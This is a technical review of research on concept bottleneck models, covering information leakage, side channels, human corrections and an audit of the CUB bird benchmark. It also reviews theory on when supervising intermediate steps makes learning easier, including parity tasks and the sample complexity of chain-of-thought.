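Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts, $W_f$ can undo $W_c$ and apply whatever linear classifier works best on $h$. The concepts' names then become irrelevant. A linear bottleneck whose "concepts" were random strings of letters still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, an image dataset with 100 kinds of object.

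To fix this, Tapli and colleagues compute the concept values with a small non-linear network. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But accuracy with random strings was still about 60%, far above the 1% expected from guessing, so much of the accuracy still doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

### Learning from an unrestricted teacher

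The accuracy gap appears once the concepts affect the answer. Tapli and colleagues compared their bottleneck with a single linear layer trained directly on the same image network. They then used that layer as a teacher for the bottleneck, a technique called distillation. For a photograph labeled only "husky", the teacher might give probabilities of 70% for husky, 25% for malamute and 5% for wolf. Training the bottleneck to match these probabilities as well as the labels teaches it which classes resemble each other.

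| Dataset | Unrestricted teacher | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.30% | 82.27% | 85.47% |
| Places365 (types of scene) | 47.33% | 33.64% | 35.44% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth of it on Places365. It acts only on the final layer, after the concept values are fixed, so it can't add information that those values lack. But it can teach the final layer to use more of any unnamed information they contain. Tapli and colleagues left this possibility for future work.

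The gap also depends on the pretrained components. With ResNet-50 as the image network, the bottleneck model reached 85.56% accuracy on ImageNet100 using concept scores from the vision-language model SAIL, and 90.12% using scores from another, SigLIP. A stronger image network, Perception Encoder, reached 96.56% without a bottleneck and 96.14% with SigLIP's concepts. The stronger network reduced the gap from 1.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But it also made fewer mistakes without the bottleneck, so adding the bottleneck increased the number of mistakes by a similar proportion for both networks, 12–14%.

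### Few concepts, mostly the wrong ones

A list of thousands of concepts is hard to read, so many designs use only a few for each image. Developers often report the share of concepts left unused, called sparsity, alongside accuracy. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add concept precision, which is the share of the concepts in use that human annotators also marked as present. Their Clarity score is the harmonic mean of the three:

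$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{sparsity}}+\frac{1}{\text{precision}}+\frac{1}{\text{accuracy}}}$$

A harmonic mean is low if any component is low, so high accuracy can't make up for poor precision. Panousis and Marcos compared two models on CUB, using all 312 original bird attributes. One took its concept scores from CLIP, and the other from a predictor trained on the human labels.

| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
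|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The first two columns are nearly the same. For each photograph, the CLIP model uses about 14 concepts, of which only two or three match the annotations. The other model uses about 11, and nearly six of them match.

The CLIP model can be accurate with so many wrong concepts because its training doesn't require selected concepts to be present in the photograph. A separate set of weights switches concepts on or off according to the image, and training adjusts those weights to improve the species prediction. If switching on "red bill" helps to separate two species of brown bird, training can reward it. Sparsity doesn't reveal this because it measures only the number of concepts that are on.

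Label-free and post-hoc bottlenecks did no better on precision, at 0.169 and 0.109. Panousis and Marcos had replaced these models' usual long concept lists with the CUB attributes to make precision measurable, so the test may be unfair to them. CUB's labels for individual photographs are also noisy, so some concepts counted as wrong may be visible. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.182 and 0.538, though the trained predictor had the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels.

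Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts behind a series of predictions and asked whether each prediction was likely to be correct. Average trust in a method correlated strongly with its Clarity score (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but had a weak negative correlation with accuracy. The study measured trust, so it doesn't show that clearer concepts helped people spot mistakes.

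### Keeping only the useful concepts

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, let an unrestricted teacher choose the concepts as well. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each hidden state using a few active features from a pool of thousands. These features have no names at first. AnyBottle finds the images on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, then locates the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Features active in those places become candidates, and each receives the score

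$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

Here $c_j$ holds feature $j$'s activity across all images, and $R$ holds the part of the teacher's output that the current features can't reproduce. The method adds the feature with the highest score, retrains the bottleneck and repeats.

A final round of training randomly removes features from the end of the list, so that the model can classify an image using only the first few. It needed two features to reach 90% confidence on an easy photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult one of a polar bear.

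AnyBottle matched its teacher's accuracy on most of six image datasets and came within two points on the others. On five of the six, it used between a sixteenth and a sixtieth as many features as a linear classifier with access to the whole pool. The selection procedure mainly reduces the number of features needed. Random selection used 231 features on average and left a gap of 2.1 points, while the full method used 145 and left a gap of 0.4.

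Because the bottleneck is trained to follow a teacher, it can copy the teacher's shortcuts. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, for example, a feature for water will score well. A weak teacher also limits the bottleneck's accuracy. On news articles, AnyBottle matched its teacher's accuracy of about 70%, while a linear classifier using all the active features reached 88%. The method can't select a feature that is missing from the pool, and it names features only after choosing them. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

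### Vectors in place of single values

A single number can record that a beak is curved but not how it curves. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept more room. As Debot and Marra describe the design, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability $c_i$:

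$$z_i=c_i\,z_i^{+}+(1-c_i)\,z_i^{-}$$

If "curved beak" has a probability $c_i$ of 0.8, the mixed vector combines 80% of the "present" vector with 20% of the "absent" vector. A neural network then predicts the answer from all the mixed vectors. A person can still correct the concept by setting $c_i$ to 1, which selects the "present" vector.

However, only $c_i$ is readable. Both vectors come from the image and can hold any information that helps with the answer, including the species itself. Correcting $c_i$ changes the proportions in which the vectors are mixed, but not what they contain. Later studies have tested how much information the vectors carry beyond the named concepts.

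### A path around the concepts

Other designs leave the concept values alone and add a separate side channel $z$, so that the answer depends on both:

$$y=f(c,z),\qquad c=g(x),\quad z=h(x)$$

The hybrid version of the post-hoc bottleneck, for example, calculates one score from the concepts and another from the image, then adds them. Debot and Marra treat concept embedding models as side-channel models too, with the vectors as $z$. Side-channel models can often match the accuracy of unrestricted ones, whatever concepts they use. In the extreme case, $f$ ignores $c$, so the named concepts have no effect on the prediction.

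To measure how far a model has gone in this direction, Debot and Marra run it twice on each image. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace $z$ with a value that doesn't depend on the image, so that only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same:

$$\text{SIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i^{\text{normal}}=y_i^{\text{concepts only}}\big]$$

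A score of 0.6 means cutting off the side channel changes four answers in ten. Debot and Marra also add a training penalty for differences between the two runs. A developer can raise the penalty's weight to make the model rely less on $z$, at some loss of accuracy, or lower it to keep more accuracy.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts (the digits themselves) were sufficient. With the penalty, models that used a neural network as $f$ stopped using the side channel and remained accurate.

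Models with a linear $f$ could not do both. For example, if the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two concept values can express the rule, even though those values contain all the necessary information. A side channel can supply the missing terms, "first but not second" and "second but not first", as extra values. Making the last step easier to read can therefore make a model rely more on side-channel values that people can't interpret.

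On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the penalty reduced a linear side-channel model's accuracy in predicting whether a person was young only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. Models trained with the penalty responded more to corrections, since more of each answer came from the values a person could change.

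SIS doesn't detect leakage, so a model could reach a perfect score by moving the unnamed information from $z$ into $c$, where cutting off the side channel would not remove it.

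## When the named states carry more than their names say

Leakage is easiest to see in a model with a single concept. Suppose bird species A and B both have red wings, and the concept is "red wing". The true value is 1 for every bird, so a label predictor given that value can only guess the species and will be right half the time. But if the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B, the label predictor can learn that values above 0.75 mean A and classify every bird correctly.

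Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's value for it and $Y$ the answer. The value leaks information about the answer when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

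If the two species in the example are equally common, the left-hand side is 1 bit and the right-hand side is 0 bits. A value can also leak information about another concept, for example if the "red wing" score reveals the beak's shape.

Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both 0.9 and 0.6 into 1, and accuracy falls back to 50%. But rounding removes only differences between values on the same side of 0.5. If training lowers species B's value to 0.4, rounding gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The label predictor can still separate the two species, but the concept is now wrong for every bird of species B. A long list of concepts can carry more extra information after rounding, because a pattern of yes and no answers can identify a species even when no single answer does.

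### The first evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee X-ray models with one concept instead of ten and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the jointly trained models predicted the grade with root mean square errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while the comparison predictor had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The predicted concept was a better guide to the grade than the true value, so it must have carried information beyond that value. Sequentially trained models also did better than the comparison predictor on nine of the ten concepts, though by much smaller margins.

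Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards the concept predictor for encoding the answer. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without this reward. They trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct output was always "no". They then froze it and trained another network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The network reached 69% accuracy, although the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%. A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and here that distance tracked the main way the digits differed.

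To find out how far this goes, Mahinpei and colleagues made up meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. The task was to decide whether the digit in an image (0, 1, 6 or 7) was even, and a network that used the pixels directly was 99% accurate.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
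|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Probabilities always carried more information than yes-or-no labels, but a hundred meaningless yes-or-no labels still gave 78% accuracy. Rounding probabilities to yes-or-no labels works better in simple cases. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the answer.

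Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted how often bird classifiers got all 112 concepts right in a photograph. A joint model with $\lambda=0.01$ did so for 0.1% of photographs, yet it named the species correctly for 82.1%. An independently trained model got every concept right for 48.1% of photographs and the species for 72.8%. Koh and colleagues had reported almost the same average concept error for these two kinds of model, so the average does not show the large difference in how their errors are distributed.

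Havasi and colleagues also built models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor. Their best version predicts each concept using the ones it has already predicted, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. It got all the concepts right for 81.4% of bird photographs and the species right for 81.7%, which is close to the species accuracy of the best leaky model. The two figures may be so similar because the model first recognises the species and then outputs the concept labels that all birds of that species share.

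### Concepts chosen at random

The random strings of letters that Tapli and colleagues used as concepts had a precedent. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, cite a 2023 finding that randomly selected concepts approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the list grows, and they prove a version of it. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$ that reads $d$ hidden values directly. Now put a concept layer in between, made of $k$ random weighted sums of those hidden values, with no training at all. The average squared error of the best linear copy of the classifier that can be built on this random layer is

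$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2, & k<d\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the hidden values in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as random concepts are added. Once there are as many concepts as hidden values, the copy is exact.

As a remedy, Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of concepts with non-zero weights to an average of five per class. Their model, VLG-CBM, also uses an object detector to check which proposed concepts are visible in the training images. The table compares it with a label-free bottleneck and an untrained random layer, all under the same limit.

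| Dataset and image network | Random layer | Label-free bottleneck | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP on ImageNet, the limit on concepts per class worked as intended, and the random layer did badly. But with ResNet-18 on CUB, the random layer reached 68.9% accuracy, 15 points higher than the label-free bottleneck. So even a model that uses only five concepts per class can get most of its accuracy from something other than what those concepts mean.

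In tests reported in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), VLG-CBM was the only method to largely avoid leakage on one dataset, but it had a leakage score of 92% on CelebA.

### An audit of the standard bird benchmark

A concept value can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each concept in their bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the legs. This happened in independently trained models as well as jointly trained ones. However, heat maps are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and the researchers suspected that existing heat-map methods might not suit concept models.

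Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues published more direct tests in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). They first compared class-level labels, which are set by majority vote and shared by all birds of a species, with the original labels for each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or about 84% counting only the labels that annotators were most certain of. Hidden body parts, variation within a species and annotators' mistakes all contribute to the disagreement.

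A concept predictor that reported exactly what the annotators recorded would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by inferring concepts from the species. That is a little too strong, because some of the disagreement is annotator error, and a more careful observer might agree with the class-level labels more often. Even a careful observer, though, could not see features that are missing from the picture, such as the colour of a leg that isn't shown.

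Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the true concepts identify a species. Classifiers given only the original labels for each photograph, without the image, reached at most 37.5% accuracy, while the accuracy reported for bottleneck models is commonly 70% or more. The researchers warn that 37.5% is a reference value and not a strict ceiling. The labels are noisy, and an image can show degrees of redness or curvature that a yes-or-no label omits. A model that scores 70% isn't necessarily using information unrelated to its named concepts, but the annotated concepts alone don't explain its score.

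To locate the extra information, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the species from a finished model's concept scores alone. They tested a joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which passes on both a vector and a readable score for each concept.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
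| Bottleneck | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Bottleneck | per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding | per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model was 15 points more accurate than its readable scores could explain. A probe on its internal vectors reached 68.6%, which indicates that the vectors held the missing information. The smaller gaps for the bottleneck model may only reflect differences in how the probe and the model's own label predictor were trained.

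Rounding lowered the concept embedding model's probe score by 13 points with per-image labels but by almost nothing with class-level ones. A model that has recognised a species can output that species' class-level labels, and the rounded values still identify the species. Rounding therefore does almost nothing to prevent this on the class-level version of CUB, which most researchers use.

### Where the evidence for a concept comes from

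A standard image network can use the whole photograph to score "red wing". Saralajew and colleagues compared a standard network with BagNets, whose features each depend on a single small square of the image. They trained the networks to predict only the concepts, using class-level labels, and then measured how well a probe could predict the species from the concept scores.

| Area visible to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
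|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet-50 model's concept scores appears to come from outside the local patch. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. It moved the scores away from the concept labels and towards whatever separates species.

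The drop from 72% to 43% is only a rough measure of illegitimate information. Small patches also exclude legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a whole wing, and changing the network may alter more than the visible area. Saralajew and colleagues note both points. They also observe that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference value, but the match is looser than it looks because that value came from per-image labels, and the 33-pixel model reached only 25% when trained on those.

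Because each score in these models comes from one patch, the researchers could check whether it was the right patch. They counted a score as correctly located if its patch was within 15% of the bird's bounding-box diagonal from the relevant body part. The model trained on class-level labels located 80% of head concepts correctly but only 18% of body concepts. Its scores for bodies, wings and tails came mostly from patches on the head. The head distinguishes species very well, and with class-level labels, whatever identifies the species also predicts the colour of its tail. Training on per-image labels changed the rates to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies. The rates for tails and legs remained very low, at 8% and 4%.

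The last test blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. If the "red wing" score is grounded in the wing, blurring the wing should lower it more than blurring something else. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, which was 0.36 more than blurring a random area. Most of that effect came from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.76 when the head was blurred. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

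The concept embedding model's human-readable scores run from 0 to 1. Blurring the relevant part of the image lowered the score by only 0.03, almost the same as blurring an unrelated part, yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

### Why corrections go wrong

The bird of species B in the earlier example has a "red wing" score of 0.6. A person sees that its wings are red and changes the score to 1. The correction is accurate, but it turns a right prediction into a wrong one because the label predictor has learned that scores above 0.75 mean species A.

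Havasi and colleagues measured this on birds and on hospital records, where the task was to calculate an early-warning score from a patient's vital signs. Sequential and joint models that passed probabilities quickly became less accurate as a simulated person corrected more concepts, and they still made mistakes after every concept had been corrected. Models that passed yes-or-no values became more accurate with corrections. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped their sequential bird model, so the damage depends on the setup. One likely factor is the value used for each correction, because Koh and colleagues used values typical of the model's own outputs instead of exact zeros and ones.

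Poor grounding causes a related problem when people correct scores. Suppose a model's "curved beak" score depends on the general look of a few species. During training, the label predictor learns to use a high score as evidence for those species. If a person sees a curved beak on a different bird and sets the score to 1, the label predictor still uses it as evidence for the original species. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but don't test corrections directly. Their blurring results suggest a further difficulty for the concept embedding model. If hiding a wing changes the answer but not the "red wing" score, nothing shows the person which value to correct.

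### The case for some leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that removing all leakage, for example by training the two modules independently and passing only yes-or-no concepts, lowers accuracy because the modules can't adapt to each other. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are almost never complete, so a model with no leakage can't be more accurate than the listed concepts allow. Mahinpei and colleagues had a small example in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive. A model given only the signs of two of them can be at most 75% accurate. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90%, because its values also carried information about the third number.

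Espinosa Zarlenga therefore distinguishes benign leakage from other kinds. Split the model's representation of concept $i$ into a part $\bar C_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$I(\bar C_i;Y\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(C_i;Y\mid C_{-i})$$

Here $X$ is the image, $R$ is all the residuals, and $-i$ means every concept except $i$. The first condition requires the residuals to hold all the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the named concepts. The second requires everything concept $i$ contributes to the answer to be in the part a person can change. The 0.9 and 0.6 for "red wing" don't meet both conditions, because correcting the number also overwrites the extra information in it.

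The second condition is hard to optimise directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a simple training penalty that seems to encourage both conditions. The method replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values, runs the label predictor again and penalises any error in the answer. The model must then learn to use correct concept values together with whatever the residuals add.

The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the penalty, reached 73.3%. The larger model predicted the concepts about as well as the independent one, and its accuracy rose as a simulated person corrected them. Without the penalty, corrections had little effect on a model with many unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average,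 the 500-value model shared 4.3 of them with the independent model, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models with different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

These results show that a model can carry extra information and still respond to corrections. They are weaker support for leakage in general, because the 500 unnamed values are a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as leakage, but they give the extra information its own place, so it doesn't need to be encoded in the value for "red wing". The weight comparison also leaves out the other 517 values, which could together contribute more to an answer than the top five do. Accurate concept predictions also don't show that the concepts are grounded, as the audit found on the same birds.

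Still, when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage also gives only a partial explanation, and here it was 26 points less accurate. A developer who needs that accuracy is better off with a model that keeps the extra information separate and still responds to corrections.

### Telling harmless leakage from harmful

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but they want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the concepts. Showing that a particular model's leakage is harmless would require evidence about both the named values and the unnamed information.

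If a "red wing" score measures what its name says, blurring the wing should lower it more than blurring the tail does. Correcting the score should also improve the model's answer on average. The corrections need to describe what is visible in the individual photograph, because class-level labels give away the species and would make the test too easy.

Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would show how many answers depend on the unnamed information, which a user needs to know even if the leakage is benign. Testing the model on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds would also help. The extra accuracy should mostly remain if the unnamed values describe a feature missing from the list, such as tail shape, and disappear if they describe the water behind the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem for neural networks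 in general and leaves them aside.

The evidence comes from different models. The audit tested grounding but not corrections, while the defence of leakage tested corrections and concept accuracy but did not include a comparable test of grounding. A model with 500 unnamed values that responds well to corrections might still use a bird's head to predict the features of its tail.

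## Why supervising the steps can make learning easier or harder

Labels for intermediate states restrict a model, but they also give it more to learn from. Koh and colleagues' sequential model, for example, needed fewer knee X-rays than the end-to-end model. Theorists have studied tasks that divide into steps, comparing training data that include the result of every step with data that include only the final answer. The differences they have found range from none to exponential. Some are in the number of examples needed, some are in the amount of computation, and some appear only with a particular training method.

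### Certifying a system that almost never fails

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that a system built from meaningful modules can need exponentially fewer training examples than an end-to-end one. They work at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and their example is a self-driving car. An end-to-end network would turn camera and radar data directly into steering and acceleration. A modular system would use separate modules to detect vehicles, find the lanes and choose a manoeuvre.

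Suppose the developers need a failure rate of at most $\epsilon$. A system with a failure rate of $2\epsilon$ would fail, on average, once every $1/(2\epsilon)$ examples. With far fewer examples, they can't tell it from an acceptable system. Testing the whole system therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ examples, and training it probably takes many more.

A modular system can avoid this if an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, the camera module must miss a vehicle, the radar module must miss it too, and the vehicle must be directly ahead. Call these events $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and assume that earlier events make each later one at most $c$ times as likely as usual. Then

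$$P(\text{accident})\le c^T\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(z_t)$$

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and $c=1.1$, the bound is about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, about 23 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would establish this bound with 99% confidence. Testing the whole system for such a low rate would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples. Each further event multiplies the number of examples needed to test the whole system but hardly changes the number needed to test the parts.

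The bound depends heavily on the assumption about $c$, which can't be confirmed with the same 23 million examples. If one example in a billion contains an ice storm that blinds both sensors while a car is directly ahead, the true accident rate is at least $10^{-9}$, nearly a billion times the bound, yet the test data would very probably contain no such storm. The full result also adds the rate of failures that happen when every module works correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this rate is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure, but the rate would also include failures caused by any danger that the designers forgot to assign to a module.

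The proof shows that modules can reduce the testing needed to certify a very low failure rate, provided that their failures are nearly independent. The paper presents its conclusion as one about training, but the proof doesn't show that modules are easier to train.

### Modules that learn alone but not together

Glasmachers built a module with 94 weights that had to copy a number from 1 to 10 through a layer of four units. A single module learned this easily. He then stacked several modules and trained them together with only the final output as a target. The training effort grew about tenfold with each added module, and with five modules, eight of ten runs failed to learn the task within the limit of a billion gradient computations.

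Stacking these modules on a working digit classifier had a similar effect. The classifier reached about 99.3% accuracy by itself. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, none learned anything. Starting from well-trained image filters didn't help.

In another experiment, one module learned to predict how moves would affect a robot on a small grid, and another learned to choose five moves in advance. Bad predictions led to bad plans, which kept the robot away from the parts of the grid that the predictor needed to learn from. Training the modules together worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot ended up just turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned easily when trained alone, so training the predictor first and then the planner solved the problem.

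Glasmachers admits that the problems are contrived and that he has no general method for training modules separately. The stacked modules also use functions that can weaken the training signal as it passes back through many layers, so part of the difficulty may come from this design. Still, the experiments show that training a whole network at once can fail to find a solution the network is able to represent, even when the network is small enough to train quickly in parts.

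Training a module alone requires a target for its output. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trace the idea of supervising intermediate results to Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio, whose paper *Knowledge Matters* first appeared in 2013. Gülçehre and Bengio proposed that hints about intermediate results are crucial for keeping training out of bad local minima, which are weight settings that are far from the best but that no small change improves.

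### The parity of a hidden set of bits

Wies and colleagues analyse a task for which step labels make an extreme difference. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits in half of the positions, meaning whether they contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The learner isn't given those positions.

Take the eight bits 10110100, and let the positions that matter be 1, 3, 6 and 8. They hold the bits 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". The task splits into steps that each combine two values:

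| Step | Combines | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positions 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | even |
| 2 | positions 6 and 8 | 1, 0 | odd |
| Answer | results of steps 1 and 2 | even, odd | odd |

A learner trained only on final answers does no better with some of the positions than with none. If it has found positions 1, 3 and 6 but not 8, its answer is wrong whenever bit 8 is 1, which is half of the time, so it is no more accurate than guessing. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there are almost none until the whole set is right. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets.

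With step labels, the learner can find the relevant positions two at a time. The result of step 1 depends on two bits, so in a 32-bit string the learner has only 496 possible pairs to consider. Every later step combines two results the learner already has.

Wies and colleagues write the partial results after the input bits and train a network to predict each one in turn, followed by the answer. The network receives the correct earlier results during training and its own predictions during use. They prove that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the task this way with a number of updates that grows polynomially with $d$. Without step labels, gradient descent stays close to 50% accuracy unless the number of updates grows exponentially with $d$.

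They found the same pattern in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. With step labels, it easily learned the 32-bit task. They report that without step labels it had learned nothing after more than two million updates, although a footnote gives that figure for the 18-bit task.

Wies and colleagues then extend the proof to every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Any such computation breaks down into simple logic gates, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these computations can't be learned efficiently from the final answers alone.

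This result has limited practical use, because anyone who can label every gate already has the circuit and could run it. Similarly, labelling the partial parities requires knowing which positions matter. Step labels are most useful when people can judge the steps in individual cases but can't write down the rule, as when a radiologist marks bone spurs. Wies and colleagues leave open whether labels for only a few steps would give a similar advantage.

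The network in these proofs also reads the original bits before it predicts the steps, so the partial results serve as extra targets and inputs without becoming a bottleneck. The theory therefore supports labelling the steps, but not forcing all information through them. This fits Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, where the network that used attributes only as an extra training target had the lowest error.

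### Counting examples

Parity looks as if it should require an enormous amount of data, but it doesn't. If a learner has to pick one rule from a list of $N$, and one of them is correct, it can choose any rule that fits all its examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this rule has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on new inputs once the number of examples reaches

$$m=\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

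Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, show that this holds whether or not the examples include the steps. For 32-bit parity, with 600 million possible sets of positions, about 1,000 final answers are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. Computation needn't be a problem either. Each example gives an equation, modulo 2, about which positions matter, so a program that knows the task is a parity can find the set almost at once by solving a few dozen equations. The obstacle is the training method. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result for parity covers only full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at each update. They also note that other researchers have found special starting weights from which a version using a few examples at a time can learn parities efficiently.

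Joshi and colleagues study a rule that adds one symbol to a string and is applied $T$ times, each time to the longer string, with the last symbol as the answer. For an infinite set of rules, they measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign yes-or-no answers in every combination. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) sharpened several of the results. The table leaves out factors for accuracy and confidence.

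| Possible rules | Examples with final answers only | Examples with every step |
|---|---|---|
| A list of $N$ rules | $\log N$ | $\log N$ |
| VC dimension $D$ | up to about $T\times D$ | doesn't grow with $T$ |
| Weighted sums of the last $d$ bits, with a threshold | at most about $d^2$ or $Td$, whichever is smaller | about $d$ |

Hanneke and colleagues also show that, with final answers only, the number of examples needed can grow with $T$ at almost any rate from constant to linear. In one of their constructions for the linear case, the rule has a secret, endless sequence of bits. If the input matches the beginning of that sequence, the rule outputs the next bit. Otherwise, it outputs 0.

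Let $T$ be 100, and let the secret sequence begin with 100 zeros. After 100 steps, an input of one zero leads to bit 101 of the sequence, an input of two zeros leads to bit 102, and so on. A learner that sees only final answers gets one bit from each, and the bits are unrelated, so it must see many different inputs. But a single example that shows all the steps from an input of 100 zeros gives bits 101 to 200, which are the final answers for all 100 inputs.

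### Why the gap in examples has a limit

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, allow each step to be random, as it usually is when a language model picks its next word. The learner must estimate the probability that the final symbol is 1. If $m_{\text{steps}}(\epsilon)$ is the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ when training shows all $M$ steps, the number needed with final answers only satisfies

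$$m_{\text{final}}(\epsilon)\le\frac{40M}{\epsilon}\big(1+m_{\text{steps}}(\epsilon/24)\big)$$

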